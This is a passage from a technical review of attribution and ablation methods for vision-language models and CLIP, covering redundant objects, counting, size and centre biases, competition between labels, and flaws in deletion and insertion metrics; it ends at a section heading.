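| Object's tokens left intact in | Classification | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Both views | 83.3% | 72.6% |
| Global view only | 76.7% | 62.9% |
| Local view only | 73.8% | 36.2% |
| Neither view | 33.2% | 11.3% |

Removing the object from the local view lowered classification by 6.6 percentage points, and removing it from the global view lowered it by 9.5. If the two effects added up, removing both would cost 16.1 points. It actually cost 50.1, so the interaction is:

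83.3 − 76.7 − 73.8 + 33.2 = −34.0

Under the definition used here, this is redundancy, because the two views can replace each other, so removing one has little effect and removing both has a large one. Synergy would cause a large loss as soon as either view was missing and little further loss when the other was removed too. Schaumlöffel and colleagues instead describe the result as "strong synergy rather than redundancy", reasoning that each view can compensate for damage to the other but neither can when both are damaged.

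If replacing tokens never turns a wrong answer into a right one, InternVL could name between 34% and 41% of all the objects from either view alone, but not once both were gone. Under the same assumption, at most 6.6% of the objects needed both views. Without it, the share that could be named from either view alone is still at least 17%. The interaction is also negative, at about −1.3, when the four accuracies are converted from percentages to log-odds.

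For localisation, removing the global view lowered the score by 36.4 points, and removing the local view lowered it by 9.7. The interaction between the views is about −15 points, so they partly replace each other. Their Shapley values are about 44 and 17 points, so the global view gets most of the credit. It also contributes something that the local tiles don't.

Small objects are an exception to the averages. Removing the global view lowered their localisation by 64.8%, and removing the local view lowered it by 54.3%. These losses add up to 119%, but removing both views can't lower localisation by more than 100%. The interaction for small objects must therefore be positive, which is synergy in the usual sense. There were probably few such objects, though. "Small" means a box of less than 1,024 square pixels, and the dataset had already excluded objects below 0.4% of the image, which is 1,229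 square pixels in a 640 by 480 photograph, so small objects could have remained only in smaller photographs.

For large objects, removing the local view sometimes improved localisation slightly. Whether two copies of the same evidence are redundant can therefore depend on how clearly each shows the object. The same may be true of two dogs in one image. A large, clear dog could make a small one redundant, while two tiny dogs might each be too unclear to support the prediction alone.

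### Removing one item from a count

Instances of an object should not be redundant when the question asks how many there are, because each one changes the correct answer. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this on individual items in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. They trained a small VLM from scratch to count black stones in pictures of Go boards, with white stones as distractors. Each stone was exactly the size of one image patch, so it had its own token.

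They first trained a simple classifier to detect, from a token, whether its patch contained a black stone. Then they masked between one and five of the tokens it identified as black stones. Masking k tokens lowered the model's answer by exactly k. For example, masking three tokens on a board with 20 stones gives an answer of 17.

The effect of removing several stones together equals the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. Each stone contributes 1 to the number the model gives, and the interaction between any two stones is zero.

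The result is very different if the experimenter records the probability of the original answer instead of the number the model gives. If the model counts perfectly, the probability of "20" is 1 when all 20 stones are visible and 0 when any stone is missing. Each stone then has a leave-one-out drop of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/20, as if the model combined the stones with an AND. Both measurements describe the same behaviour, but the number is easier to interpret because it shows how many instances the model still counts.

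The small model is a best case for such an experiment because its image encoder has only two layers, the stones never overlap, and the test used numbers of stones within the range its training data covered. In a larger encoder, information about a dog may spread to the tokens around it, so masking only the dog's tokens might not lower the count by exactly one.

#### When the model can't count

Removing objects to study how a model counts works only if the model counts correctly to begin with. Pang and colleagues trained their model on images with up to 49 stones and on text with up to 99 characters to count. It was always right on images within that range, but its accuracy fell to zero for 50 or more stones. The simple classifier could still recover the correct number from the encoder's output, even with 120 stones.

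Qwen3-VL-32B showed a similar gap at much lower numbers. On boards of 6 by 6 positions, its accuracy began to fall sharply above about five stones and approached zero by 15. Yet a simple classifier applied to the encoder's tokens was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, and the information remained readable through the first 40 layers of the language model. Pang and colleagues don't report the masking experiment for Qwen3-VL, so it isn't known whether removing one stone lowers that model's count by one.

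An unchanged count doesn't show that the model overlooked the object that was removed. If the answer to "How many dogs are there?" stays at six after one of eight dogs is removed, the model may have encoded all eight and failed to turn them into the right number. Pang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their small model to decide whether an image and a list of characters contained the same number of items. The model was right in more than 70% of cases for much of the range from 50 to 99 items, where it could never name the number.

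Other studies of counting found the same weakness. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that the VLMs it tested struggled to count even fewer than ten black dots. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) found that models could attend to objects and still fail to count them when the picture contained competing information, so an attention map that covers all five dogs doesn't prove that the model counted five. Increasing attention to the objects in early and late layers of the language model improved the counts in both artificial scenes and real photographs, but the experiment changed attention to all the objects together, so it doesn't show what each one contributed.

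#### Number in contrastive encoders

Questions about number are even less promising for CLIP. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared images containing different numbers of randomly placed circles. Across nine CLIP models, the image vectors were generally close together regardless of the number of circles. In most models, the images' similarity to the words "fewer" and "more" also changed little. The two largest Vision Transformer designs separated the images more, but their similarity scores followed the same trend for both words.

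Removing one of five dogs may therefore barely change CLIP's similarity to "a photo of five dogs". Zhang and colleagues paired their images with "fewer" and "more", not with captions that gave the number of circles, so they didn't test this directly. An experimenter can check it quickly by scoring images of one to five dogs against captions for each number. If the matching caption doesn't score highest, the drop in similarity after removing a dog is weak evidence about counting.

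### Explaining one instance at a time

Attribution methods for object detectors, such as D-RISE and VX-CODE, avoid much of the ambiguity by explaining one predicted box at a time. Suppose a detector draws separate boxes around dogs A and B, and the experimenter wants to explain the box around A. Covering A removes that box, and the score falls from 1 to 0 because the box around B is in the wrong place to count. Covering B leaves the score at 1.

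The two dogs therefore look redundant for the answer "Yes" but not for the box. This difference is smaller if their boxes overlap. With an overlap of 0.3 and identical class probabilities, the box around dog B still gives a VX-CODE score of 0.3 after dog A is removed, so the score drops by 0.7 instead of 1.

This approach also works with a VLM that can give coordinates. The experimenter asks for a box around a dog, then measures how much the new box overlaps the original after each removal. If the model first draws the box around dog A and moves it to dog B once A is removed, it can locate either dog. Drawing the box around A when both dogs were visible doesn't prove that the model relied on A to answer "Is there a dog?"

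*Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025) applies PixelSHAP to models that return only text, using scenes with several road users. In its opening example, a model answers that the vehicle should yield at a junction with pedestrians on the pavement, near the crossing and on the crossing. A separate Shapley value for each pedestrian is meant to show which one influenced the answer.

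To test the method, three annotators picked a random object in each of 250 traffic scenes and 250 everyday photographs and wrote a question that required attention to it. They kept only scenes on which they largely agreed. The scores for individual combinations of patches are needed to tell whether one of two pedestrians on the crossing could have replaced the other, because the method's agreement with the annotators doesn't show this.

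The method typically uses 100 to 300 model runs for a scene with 10 to 15 objects. Three hundred runs are enough to test every combination of eight objects.

### Testing every combination of instances

With five dogs, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, from no dogs to all five. These are few enough to run for many photographs, and running them all gives every ablation score without sampling.

#### Preparing the images

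The experimenter outlines each dog, including its tail, lead and shadow where possible, and treats the whole dog as one region. The experimenter then paints background over all five dogs to make one empty scene, and copies the original pixels of each combination of dogs back into it to make the other 31 images. Copying back all five dogs restores the original photograph. All 32 images therefore share the same background. If a painting program filled each combination separately, it might add a bush to one version and not to another, which would affect the scores.

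The filter from the single-object studies would reject most photographs with interchangeable dogs. A better rule is to keep a photograph if the model answers correctly when all the dogs are visible and fails when all of them are removed. This still excludes photographs in which the model guesses "dog" from the lawn, but keeps those in which any one dog is enough for a correct answer.

#### Four questions about the same dogs

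The model then receives each image with four prompts: "Is there a dog?", "How many dogs are there?", a question about a detail of one particular dog, and a request for a free description. This takes 128 answers per photograph, or about twice as many if the experimenter repeats the set with dropped patches as a check on the painted background.

For a model that recognises every dog and answers perfectly, the average scores would be:

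| Recorded score | No dogs | 1 dog | 2 dogs | 3 dogs | 4 dogs | 5 dogs | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" to presence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 for each dog |
| Average number in the answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 for each dog |
| Probability of the answer "five" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/5 for each dog |
| Description mentions "dogs" in the plural | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 for each dog |
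| Correct detail of one particular dog | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 for that dog, 0 for the others |

The Shapley value of 1/5 appears in three rows with different patterns, so the curves are needed to tell them apart. The last row also requires the values for individual dogs. Its average rises steadily only because larger random groups are more likely to include the relevant dog (a group of three includes it 60% of the time), and the curve would be the same if each dog added a fifth of the score.

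For presence, the step from no dogs to one is the important part of the curve. The interaction between A and B is −1 when the other three dogs are hidden and 0 when any of them is visible. Real models will probably produce a more gradual curve, which is worth recording in both log-odds and probabilities.

To measure the model's count, the experimenter can ask for a digit and average all the digits, weighted by their probabilities. A drop of about 1 for each removed dog would match the result with the Go stones. If removing a particular dog never changes the count, but the model can count the others correctly, the model may have missed that dog or merged it with a neighbour. Five dogs are close to the number at which Qwen3-VL's counts became unreliable, so scenes with two to four are safer.

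The question about one dog should identify it by a feature that no other dog has, such as a red collar. "What colour is the dog on the left?" refers to a different dog once the leftmost one is removed. The other dogs should also differ from that dog in the detail being asked about. If all five are lying down, the model can answer "lying down" from any of them, and the question again measures redundancy.

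When a model freely describes an image of five dogs, different words depend on different dogs. The word "dogs" requires at least two to be visible, "five" requires all of them, and "a spotted puppy" may require only one. The experimenter can let the model write a new description for each altered image, or keep the original text and record how the probability of each word changes. With the original text, only the first mention of an object is informative, because the model can predict later mentions from the first.

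#### Size, position and overlap

One dog may get a higher keep-only score than another because it is larger or nearer the centre. Size and position also affect scores in scenes with different objects. The experimenter can separate these causes by swapping the two dogs' sizes and places, one at a time, in the empty scene. Suppose dog A covers 12% of the image and scores 0.9 alone, while dog B covers 3% and scores 0.6. If A is shrunk to 3% and B enlarged to 12% in their original places, and the scores become 0.6 and 0.9, size explains the difference. Swapping their places without resizing them tests position in the same way. If each dog keeps its score in both tests, something about the dogs' appearance explains the difference.

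Moving a dog also creates new edges and may make it look the wrong size for its new position. Shifting the dog by a few pixels without resizing it shows how much the editing alone changes the score. Another control is to paint over an empty area of lawn the size and shape of a dog, which changes the image without removing an instance.

The clearest results will come from images in which the dogs don't touch, because overlapping dogs are harder to handle. If dog A stands in front of dog B, removing A leaves only part of B, and the experimenter must either keep the partial dog or use an inpainting model to fill in the rest. Treating both dogs as one region avoids this problem but changes the attribution values, as the theory section showed.

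The dogs must also be some distance apart when the experimenter replaces visual tokens instead of pixels. The studies with single objects found that removing a ring of neighbouring tokens increased the damage. In LLaVA-1.5, a gap of at least three patches separates one dog's ring from the next dog and its ring. In Qwen3-VL, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so two dogs less than 32 pixels apart can share a token, and the experimenter then cannot remove one without affecting the other. Pang and colleagues avoided this by making each stone 32 pixels wide and aligning it with the token grid.

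The 32 versions of one photograph share the same dogs and background, so they don't count as 32 independent observations. A claim about how a model usually treats repeated objects needs many photographs, with the uncertainty calculated from the variation between them. Researchers should also report how many photographs show each pattern. If one dog is enough for the prediction in half of the photographs and the prediction requires several dogs in the other half, the average interaction could be close to zero even though the dogs interact in every photograph.

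## Scenes with different objects: which one the model favours

Suppose a photograph shows a large dog beside a small cat. Calling the dog the salient object could mean three things, each of which requires a different experiment to test: that the model's answer depends on the dog, that the model names it first, or that people notice it first.

How much an object influences the model's answer depends on the question. If the question is "Is there a cat?", removing the cat should change the answer, but removing the dog should not, however large the dog is. The experimenter measures each object's influence by keeping the question fixed and removing the objects one at a time and in combination.

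Priority means which object the model favours when the question doesn't mention any. The experimenter either asks for a description and records which object the model names first, or scores the image against a label for each object and records which label scores highest. Repeating the test after changing one object's size or position helps to show why the model favours one object over another.

Researchers study what people notice first by tracking their eye movements, since experiments on a model can't measure it. According to work cited in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026), people tend to look near the centre of a picture, partly because photographers put their subject there and partly because viewers start there by habit. The squares that people marked for Zhu and colleagues' dataset instead show which parts of the image they thought had influenced their answer to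 a given question.

### Larger objects

The best evidence on priority comes from CLIP and similar encoders, because researchers can compare the vector for a scene with a vector for each object in it. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, generated about 190,000 scenes with two to five different objects, which let them control the size of each one. For scenes with one large object and three small ones, they checked which picture of a single object had the vector closest to that of the scene. They also compared COCO photographs with the names of the objects in them:

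| Model | Large object closest, generated scenes | Largest object's name closest, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| CLIP trained on DataComp | 85.2% | 46.6% |
| SigLIP | 77.7% | 47.1% |
| Equal chance for four objects | 25% | 25% |

The shares for the four objects add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out cases where the closest match was an object not in the scene. Some of the samples seem small. OpenAI's percentages for the generated scenes are consistent with a sample of only 23 cases, with the large object the closest match in 15. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 45% to 81%, still well above an even share of 25%.

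The generated scenes are stronger evidence that size itself matters, because the largest object in an ordinary photograph is often also the photographer's subject and placed in the middle.

Abbasi and colleagues suggest that a large object has more influence because it covers more patches. In 8,000 scenes, the class token, which becomes CLIP's summary of the image, gave more total attention to the large object than to the smaller ones. But this would happen even if every patch received the same attention, since an object with 60 patches would get four times as much as one with 15. The result fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that a patch of a large object has more influence than a patch of a small one.

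The order of objects in a caption also affects the match, because CLIP's text encoder gives the most weight to the first object mentioned. In a sample of 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION, captions tended to mention the largest object early. In one test, models chose between a correct caption and one that replaced an object with something absent from the image. On COCO, OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 63.5% of the time when the correct caption began with the largest object and the false one began with the absent object. When those objects came last, it chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. An experimenter who scores a photograph against "a dog and a cat" should therefore also score it against "a cat and a dog".

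The image vector can contain information about the cat even when "dog" is the closest label. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear classifiers to read the attributes of individual objects from CLIP's image vectors. Their accuracy was about 0.9 for scenes with two objects and about 0.6, still well above chance, for scenes with many.

### Objects near the edge

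Chew and colleagues tested the effect of position using photographs of an object on, under or beside a table or chair. The models chose among four answers to "What is in this image?": the object, the furniture, both (the correct answer), or something absent. Objects on the furniture were usually near the centre of the photograph, and those under or beside it were further out.

| Model | Object near the centre | Object off-centre |
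|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% |
| SigLIP | 97.1% | 69.6% |

All 17 models did worse with off-centre objects. OpenCLIP scored 10.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its errors weren't random. In the paper's main example, moving a pot away from the centre shifted the probability from "a pot and a chair" to "a chair".

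These photographs don't fully isolate the effect of position, because an object under a table may also be in shadow or partly hidden. A second test avoided this problem by placing small pictures of single objects on textured backgrounds, either in the central cell of a grid or in its outer ring. Accuracy was lower in the outer ring at every size tested. Since each image contained only one object, competition from a central object can't explain the difference.

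To see what happens inside CLIP, Chew and colleagues approximated the image vector as a weighted sum of the vectors for a few words. For a photograph of a dog and a table with the dog at the centre, "table" had a weight of 0.121 and "dog" 0.034. With the dog at the edge, the weight of "table" rose to 0.145 and no word for a dog was among the top eight. They describe the concept of a dog as vanishing from the vector.

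The list doesn't quite show that. The eighth word had a weight of 0.0072, so "dog" could have had any weight below this and still been left out. When the researchers drew a red circle around the dog, "dog" returned to the list with a weight of only 0.0053. "Pets" also appeared, at 0.026, which is better evidence that the circle had an effect. The method also pushes small weights to exactly zero to keep the list short, so even a weight of zero wouldn't prove that the vector contained no information about the dog.

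Attention maps suggest that the class token loses information about objects near the edge of the image. In the final layer, it attended mainly to the central object, while other tokens still attended to objects near the edge. Generative VLMs such as LLaVA pass the patch tokens to the language model instead of relying on the class token, so a centre bias measured in CLIP's image vector may not carry over to a VLM that uses the same encoder.

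### More objects, lower similarity to each

CLIP's image vectors have a fixed length, so adding an object leaves less room for the others. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, show that the best vector for an image of two objects points in the direction of the sum of their separate vectors. If the vectors for n different objects are at right angles and count equally, the similarity to each is:

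Similarity to each object = 1/√n

This gives 1 for one object, 0.71 for two, 0.5 for four and 0.35 for eight. If the dog counts twice as much as the cat because it is larger, the similarities are 2/√5 = 0.89 for the dog and 1/√5 = 0.45 for the cat. Real image-text similarities are much lower.

The formula describes an ideal encoder. To test how closely a real CLIP model follows the formula, an experimenter can add objects to a scene one at a time and record the image's similarity to "dog" after each addition.

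Any such effect would also change ablation results. In the idealised example with two equal objects, removing the cat raises the similarity to "dog" from 0.71 to 1, although the dog hasn't changed. A map of the "dog" similarity would give the cat a negative value only because the cat took up part of the vector. Drops are also hard to compare between photographs, because the starting score is very different when the removed object is the only one in the scene than when it is one of six.

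### People beside vehicles

In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied why CLIP often misses people next to a dominant vehicle. In a photograph of a person, a motorcycle and a car, the activation map for "motorcycle" was strong but also covered the person, while the map for "person" barely marked the person. They propose that training on captions that describe whole images led CLIP to encode the dominant object first and treat everything else as its context.

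The evidence for this explanation is mainly a few such maps. CLIP has no general difficulty with people, since "person" had the highest accuracy of the 80 COCO categories. The hardest categories were mostly small items or accessories, such as computer mice, toasters and baseball gloves.

The study also reports that CLIP detected only about one object per COCO photograph, although the photographs average 2.9 labels. The scoring may partly explain this. CLIP's probabilities for the 80 categories add up to one, so at most one category can have a probability above a half.

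A better sign that dominant objects keep the model from detecting others comes from an experiment with cropping. The researchers took 20 random crops of each photograph and used the crops' scores to raise the scores of labels the model had missed in the full image. On COCO, this raised mean average precision, which measures how well the scores rank images with an object above images without it, from 64.9% to 70.6%. Cropping can remove the motorcycle, but it also enlarges the person, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two mattered.

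Ablation could separate these explanations. If painting out the motorcycle raises the similarity to "person" while the person stays the same size, the motorcycle was suppressing that similarity. If painting out the person lowers the similarity to "motorcycle", CLIP's match to "motorcycle" partly depended on the person.

### Competition between labels

Objects also affect each other's labels when CLIP converts similarities into probabilities, because an object that supports one label lowers the probability of the others. In the first section's example, covering the cat raised the probability of "dog" from 0.73 to 0.98 only because the cat supported a different label.

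The size of this effect depends on the labels the experimenter supplies. With "dog" and "cat" as the candidates, the leave-one-out drop for the cat is 0.73 − 0.98 = −0.25. If the candidates are "dog" and "car" and the similarity to "car" is 0.15, the probability of "dog" is 0.9999 whether or not the cat is visible, so the drop is zero.

A rise in probability can even hide the fact that the cat was helping. Suppose again that the factor is 100 and that covering the cat lowers the similarity to "cat" from 0.23 to 0.20:

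| Role of the cat | Similarity to "dog" before | Similarity to "dog" after | Probability of "dog" before | Probability of "dog" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only supports the rival label | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Also takes up room in the image vector | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.999 |
| Provides context that supports "dog" | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The probability rises in all three cases, even the last one, where the cat was evidence for "dog". Recording the similarity to each label separately distinguishes the three cases.

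*Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) uses RISE to show the effect in an ordinary image classifier. One picture contained a dog, a cat and an area with neither. As the masks left more of the picture visible, the empty area's value for "dog" moved closer to the dog's own, because that area was usually visible when the dog was. The cat's value stayed low because the cat lowered the probability of "dog" whenever it was visible.

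Competition can also affect parts of the object itself. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, masks that left most of the image visible produced a map with very low values for the eyes and snout. These features also raised the probabilities of "Shih-Tzu" and "pug", two other short-faced breeds. Someone reading the map could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored the dog's face, when the face was evidence for several breeds.

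Generative VLMs have the same problem with some questions. For "Which animal is in the picture?", "dog" and "cat" compete for probability as the first word of the answer. Asking "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a cat?" separately avoids this, but it measures how image regions influence two separate answers and no longer shows which animal the model would name first.

#### gScoreCAM and the apple labelled "iPod"

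*gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to find out which objects CLIP uses. The method works mainly on convolutional versions of CLIP, whose last layer produces thousands of channels, each a coarse map of where some feature appears. It selects the 300 channels with the highest gradients and uses each one to mask the photograph. CLIP scores each masked photograph against a text, and the method adds the channels into one map, weighted by these scores. ScoreCAM, an older method, uses all 3,072 channels and took about 56 seconds per map, compared with 7 for gScoreCAM.

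A map counted as successful if a box drawn around its highlighted area overlapped the named object's box by at least half. On COCO, gScoreCAM succeeded in 20.8% of cases, ScoreCAM in 20.4%, Grad-CAM in 11.6% and RISE in 7.3%. Choosing gScoreCAM's 300 channels at random instead of by gradient still gave 18.6%, so most of its advantage over Grad-CAM and RISE didn't depend on how the channels were selected. For all the methods compared, the highlighted area overlapped less with the named object when a photograph contained more kinds of object.

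The paper's maps don't show which of two objects CLIP favours, although its subtitle is about which objects CLIP is looking at. Each map starts from a text that names the object, so the map for "racket" shows only which regions support "racket". The same would be true of a map for "tennis player".

The method is more useful for explaining a known mistake. For a photograph of an apple, CLIP assigned a probability of 85.6% to "Granny Smith" and 0.4% to "iPod". With a piece of paper reading "iPod" attached to the apple, the probabilities were 0.1% and 99.7%. The maps for the two labels still separated the apple from the paper. The researchers conclude that CLIP could distinguish the objects and that the error arose because the image contained two objects but could receive only one label.

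With a factor of 100, a ratio of 99.7 to 0.1 requires similarities that differ by only ln(997)/100, or about 0.07. So the similarity to "Granny Smith" may have changed very little, even though its probability fell almost to zero.

### Object or background

The object may also compete with its surroundings. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, developed Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI) to measure how much of CLIP's score comes from each. The method has four steps:

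1. It groups the image's patch vectors into clusters of similar patches, seven in the paper's examples.
2. For each cluster, it blocks attention to those patches in every layer and head of the image encoder.
3. It records how much the similarity to a chosen text drops.
4. It divides each drop by the sum of all the drops and colours the cluster accordingly.

CCI hides whole clusters, so it can remove an object in one step, which makes duplicated evidence within the object less of a problem. It also measures similarity to a single text, so other labels don't affect the score. On ImageNet, it had a deletion area of 0.181, compared with 0.246 for the next-best method.

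The fourth step can distort the map when a cluster suppresses the score. If hiding the dog lowers the similarity by 0.05 and hiding the cat raises it by 0.04, the drops sum to 0.01, and dividing by that sum gives the dog a value of 5 and the cat −4. The unscaled drops are easier to interpret.

Agarwal and colleagues used the maps to sort CLIP's classification errors. They outlined the object in each image and attributed each error to the object or the background, whichever overlapped more with the map for the predicted class. The background drove only 9.1% of errors on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimals, a dataset designed to test whether CLIP relies on the backgrounds of animal photographs.

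In images with artificially varied backgrounds, the background accounted for 15.6% of the errors of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. Shrinking the object as well raised this share to 33.9%, which agrees with the finding that larger objects have more influence. However, a map of the same size overlaps a small object less and the background more, so the sorting rule alone may explain part of the increase.

### The right region and a wrong answer

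CLIP relied on the object in many of the remaining errors. The map covered the animal when CLIP labelled a jaguar as a cheetah, and the face when it labelled a chimpanzee as a siamang, a kind of gibbon. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the predicted and correct classes looked alike. Confusions between similar-looking classes made up 46.6% of the errors on ImageNet and 60.4% on CounterAnimals.

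In the opposite case, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, by relying on the surrounding water. A map that highlights the right object is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. In the previous section's counting experiments, generative VLMs could also attend to all the objects and still give the wrong number.

When a model confuses two similar animals, a map for the wrong label explains little, because the animal's face probably supports both labels. A map of the difference between the image's similarities to the two labels is more informative. If covering a jaguar's spots lowers the similarity to "jaguar" by 0.03 and to "cheetah" by 0.05, the spots support both labels but favour "cheetah" by 0.02.

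### Giving people and models the same masks

Researchers can compare models with people by hiding the same image regions from both. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) used this method on 200 images, half from COCO and half from films showing complicated social situations. Murlidaran and Eckstein covered about a third of each image with a soft-edged black window in one of three positions. Sixty people described the masked images, 20 for each position, and nobody saw more than one version of the same image. Nine models from 2017 to 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, also described them.

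A language model converted each description into a vector, which the researchers compared with the vector for a description of the unmasked image. A large drop in similarity meant that the covered region was important. In one film scene, people flee a burning town while a woman looks back. With one of the masks applied, the sample descriptions by a person and by Gemini both mentioned the woman but not the fire.

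For each image, the researchers correlated the three similarities for a model with the three for people. They counted an error if this correlation was more than two standard deviations below the average correlation between people. The newer models made almost none of the other types of error in the study, such as missing or inventing objects, but they still occasionally relied on different regions from people.

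With only three masks per image, each correlation is very uncertain. If two sets of three values are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation is above 0.9 about one time in seven. A window covering a third of the image can also hide several objects, so the test shows which areas mattered but not which object. Painting out each object separately for both people and models would give a more detailed comparison.

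The instructions matter too, because the newer models had to guess in one sentence what was happening and leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene. The experiment therefore measures which regions people and models need to describe a situation. A person may first notice something else, such as a bright dress.

The result looks very different from the negative correlation Xing and colleagues found between their maps and human attention, perhaps because Murlidaran and Eckstein tested people and models with the same removal method.

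### Which claims each experiment supports

For the photograph of the large dog and the small cat, the experiments support these claims:

| Experiment and result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the dog changes the answer to a fixed question | The answer to that question depends on the dog | Whether the model would name the dog first |
| "Dog" has the highest similarity or probability among the labels | The dog has priority for that list of labels | Whether the image vector also contains the cat |
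| The model names the dog first in a free description | The dog has priority for that prompt | Whether size, position or something else is the reason |
| Enlarging the cat makes the model name it first | Size affects priority in that scene | How often size decides priority in ordinary photographs |
| Hiding the cat raises the probability of "dog" | The cat lowers the probability of "dog" for that list of labels | Whether the cat also provides evidence for "dog" |
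| A linear classifier finds the cat in the image vector | Information about the cat is present | Whether the model uses it to answer |
| Hiding the dog changes people's and the model's descriptions equally | Both descriptions depend on the dog | Whether people notice the dog first |
| Eye tracking shows that people look at the dog first | The dog attracts people's gaze first | Which object the model relies on |

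## Tests of whether an attribution is correct

Two attribution methods often give different maps for the same prediction, and there is usually no independent record of which image regions the model used. Most studies judge the maps by deletion and insertion curves or by the pointing game (all defined in the first section), but each of these can give a wrong map a good score.

### Deletion and insertion curves

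A deletion curve removes regions much as an ablation method does when it builds its map, so both can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the sharp edges of a black rectangle placed on the lawn lower the score for "dog". A method that blacks out regions will rank that piece of lawn highly, and a deletion curve that also uses black fill will seem to confirm the ranking.

Some methods optimise the curves directly. EAGLE, the search method of Chen and colleagues, scores a set of regions by its keep-only score plus one minus the score of everything else. For a one-token answer, adding this objective up over all N steps of a ranking gives:

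Sum of the objective = N × (insertion area + 1 − deletion area)

EAGLE tries to maximize the sum, so if the evaluation uses the same regions, steps and fill as the search, EAGLE's good areas mainly show that the search works. *Learn to Rank* (2026) goes further and trains an attribution network on a differentiable approximation of the two measures.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, note that a ranking found by brute-force search for the largest effect can count as a valid explanation. That is reasonable if the question is which regions change the score when a particular fill covers them. But the areas are a poor way to compare a method that optimises them with methods that don't.

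The two curves can also rank methods differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply concentrated maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. In the CLIP results of Izadi and colleagues, RISE came second of 11 methods on insertion and ninth on deletion.

Maps that ignore the model altogether show how much the scores mean. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, included two of these in a comparison on 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes:

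| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| iGOS++ | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gupta and colleagues' own method | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| An earlier mask-optimisation method | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Random values | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A blob at the centre of the image | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The random map beat two attribution methods on deletion, probably because scattered grey pixels damage every part of the picture. The central blob matched the best area under the insertion curve in this table because the main object is often in the middle.

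#### Two identical dogs

Duplicate evidence causes a different problem. The first section showed that a map does badly on deletion if it ranks the second of two dogs last, but that low score isn't always deserved. Divide a photograph into ten equal regions, with dog A in one, an identical dog B in another and lawn in the other eight. Suppose that the score is 1 while either dog is visible and 0 otherwise:

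| Order of importance in the map | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Dog A, dog B, lawn | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Dog A, lawn, dog B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lawn, dog A, dog B | 0.95 | 0.15 |

With the second ranking, the deletion curve stays at 1 while dog A and all the lawn are removed, and it falls only when dog B is removed. If the model relies on A and uses B only as a backup, this ranking is a fair description of the model. Yet it gets the same deletion area as a ranking that puts all the lawn first.

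Stopping the deletion test early, a common precaution, makes this worse. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) stops the test once 15% of the pixels are removed, because heavily masked images are unlike anything in the training data. Here each dog covers 10% of the image, so the test would end before both were removed, and even the first ranking would show no drop.

### Masks that support a wrong answer

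A small set of patches that preserves the prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search can sometimes find such a set for an answer the model rejects on the full image. Gupta and colleagues took a photograph for which a classifier gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001, then optimised a mask for "frog". When the insertion test restored pixels in the order given by this mask, the area under the curve of the "frog" probability was about 0.71. The positions of the grey pixels can themselves affect the prediction, so the visible pixels need not be the reason for the answer.

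Gupta and colleagues therefore make a map for every label and compare its insertion area with the label's probability on the full image:

Completeness = insertion area / probability, capped at 1

Soundness = probability / insertion area, capped at 1

In one photograph, the classifier gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. One version of the method produced insertion areas of 0.65 and 0.15, close to the probabilities. A second version, with a weaker smoothness penalty, produced 0.70 and 0.29. Its soundness for "desktop computer" is about 0.4, compared with about 0.9 for the first version, but it would look like the better version in a test that checked only "desk".

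A method can score well on soundness just by returning the same map for every label, as one of the compared methods did. Researchers can detect this by checking completeness for the less likely labels too.

The same check works for a VLM. If a search finds a few patches that are enough for the model to answer "Yes" to "Is there a dog?", the experimenter can repeat the search on the same photograph with "Is there a giraffe?" If the search also finds a small set that produces "Yes" for the giraffe, the set for "dog" is weak evidence.

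### The pointing game

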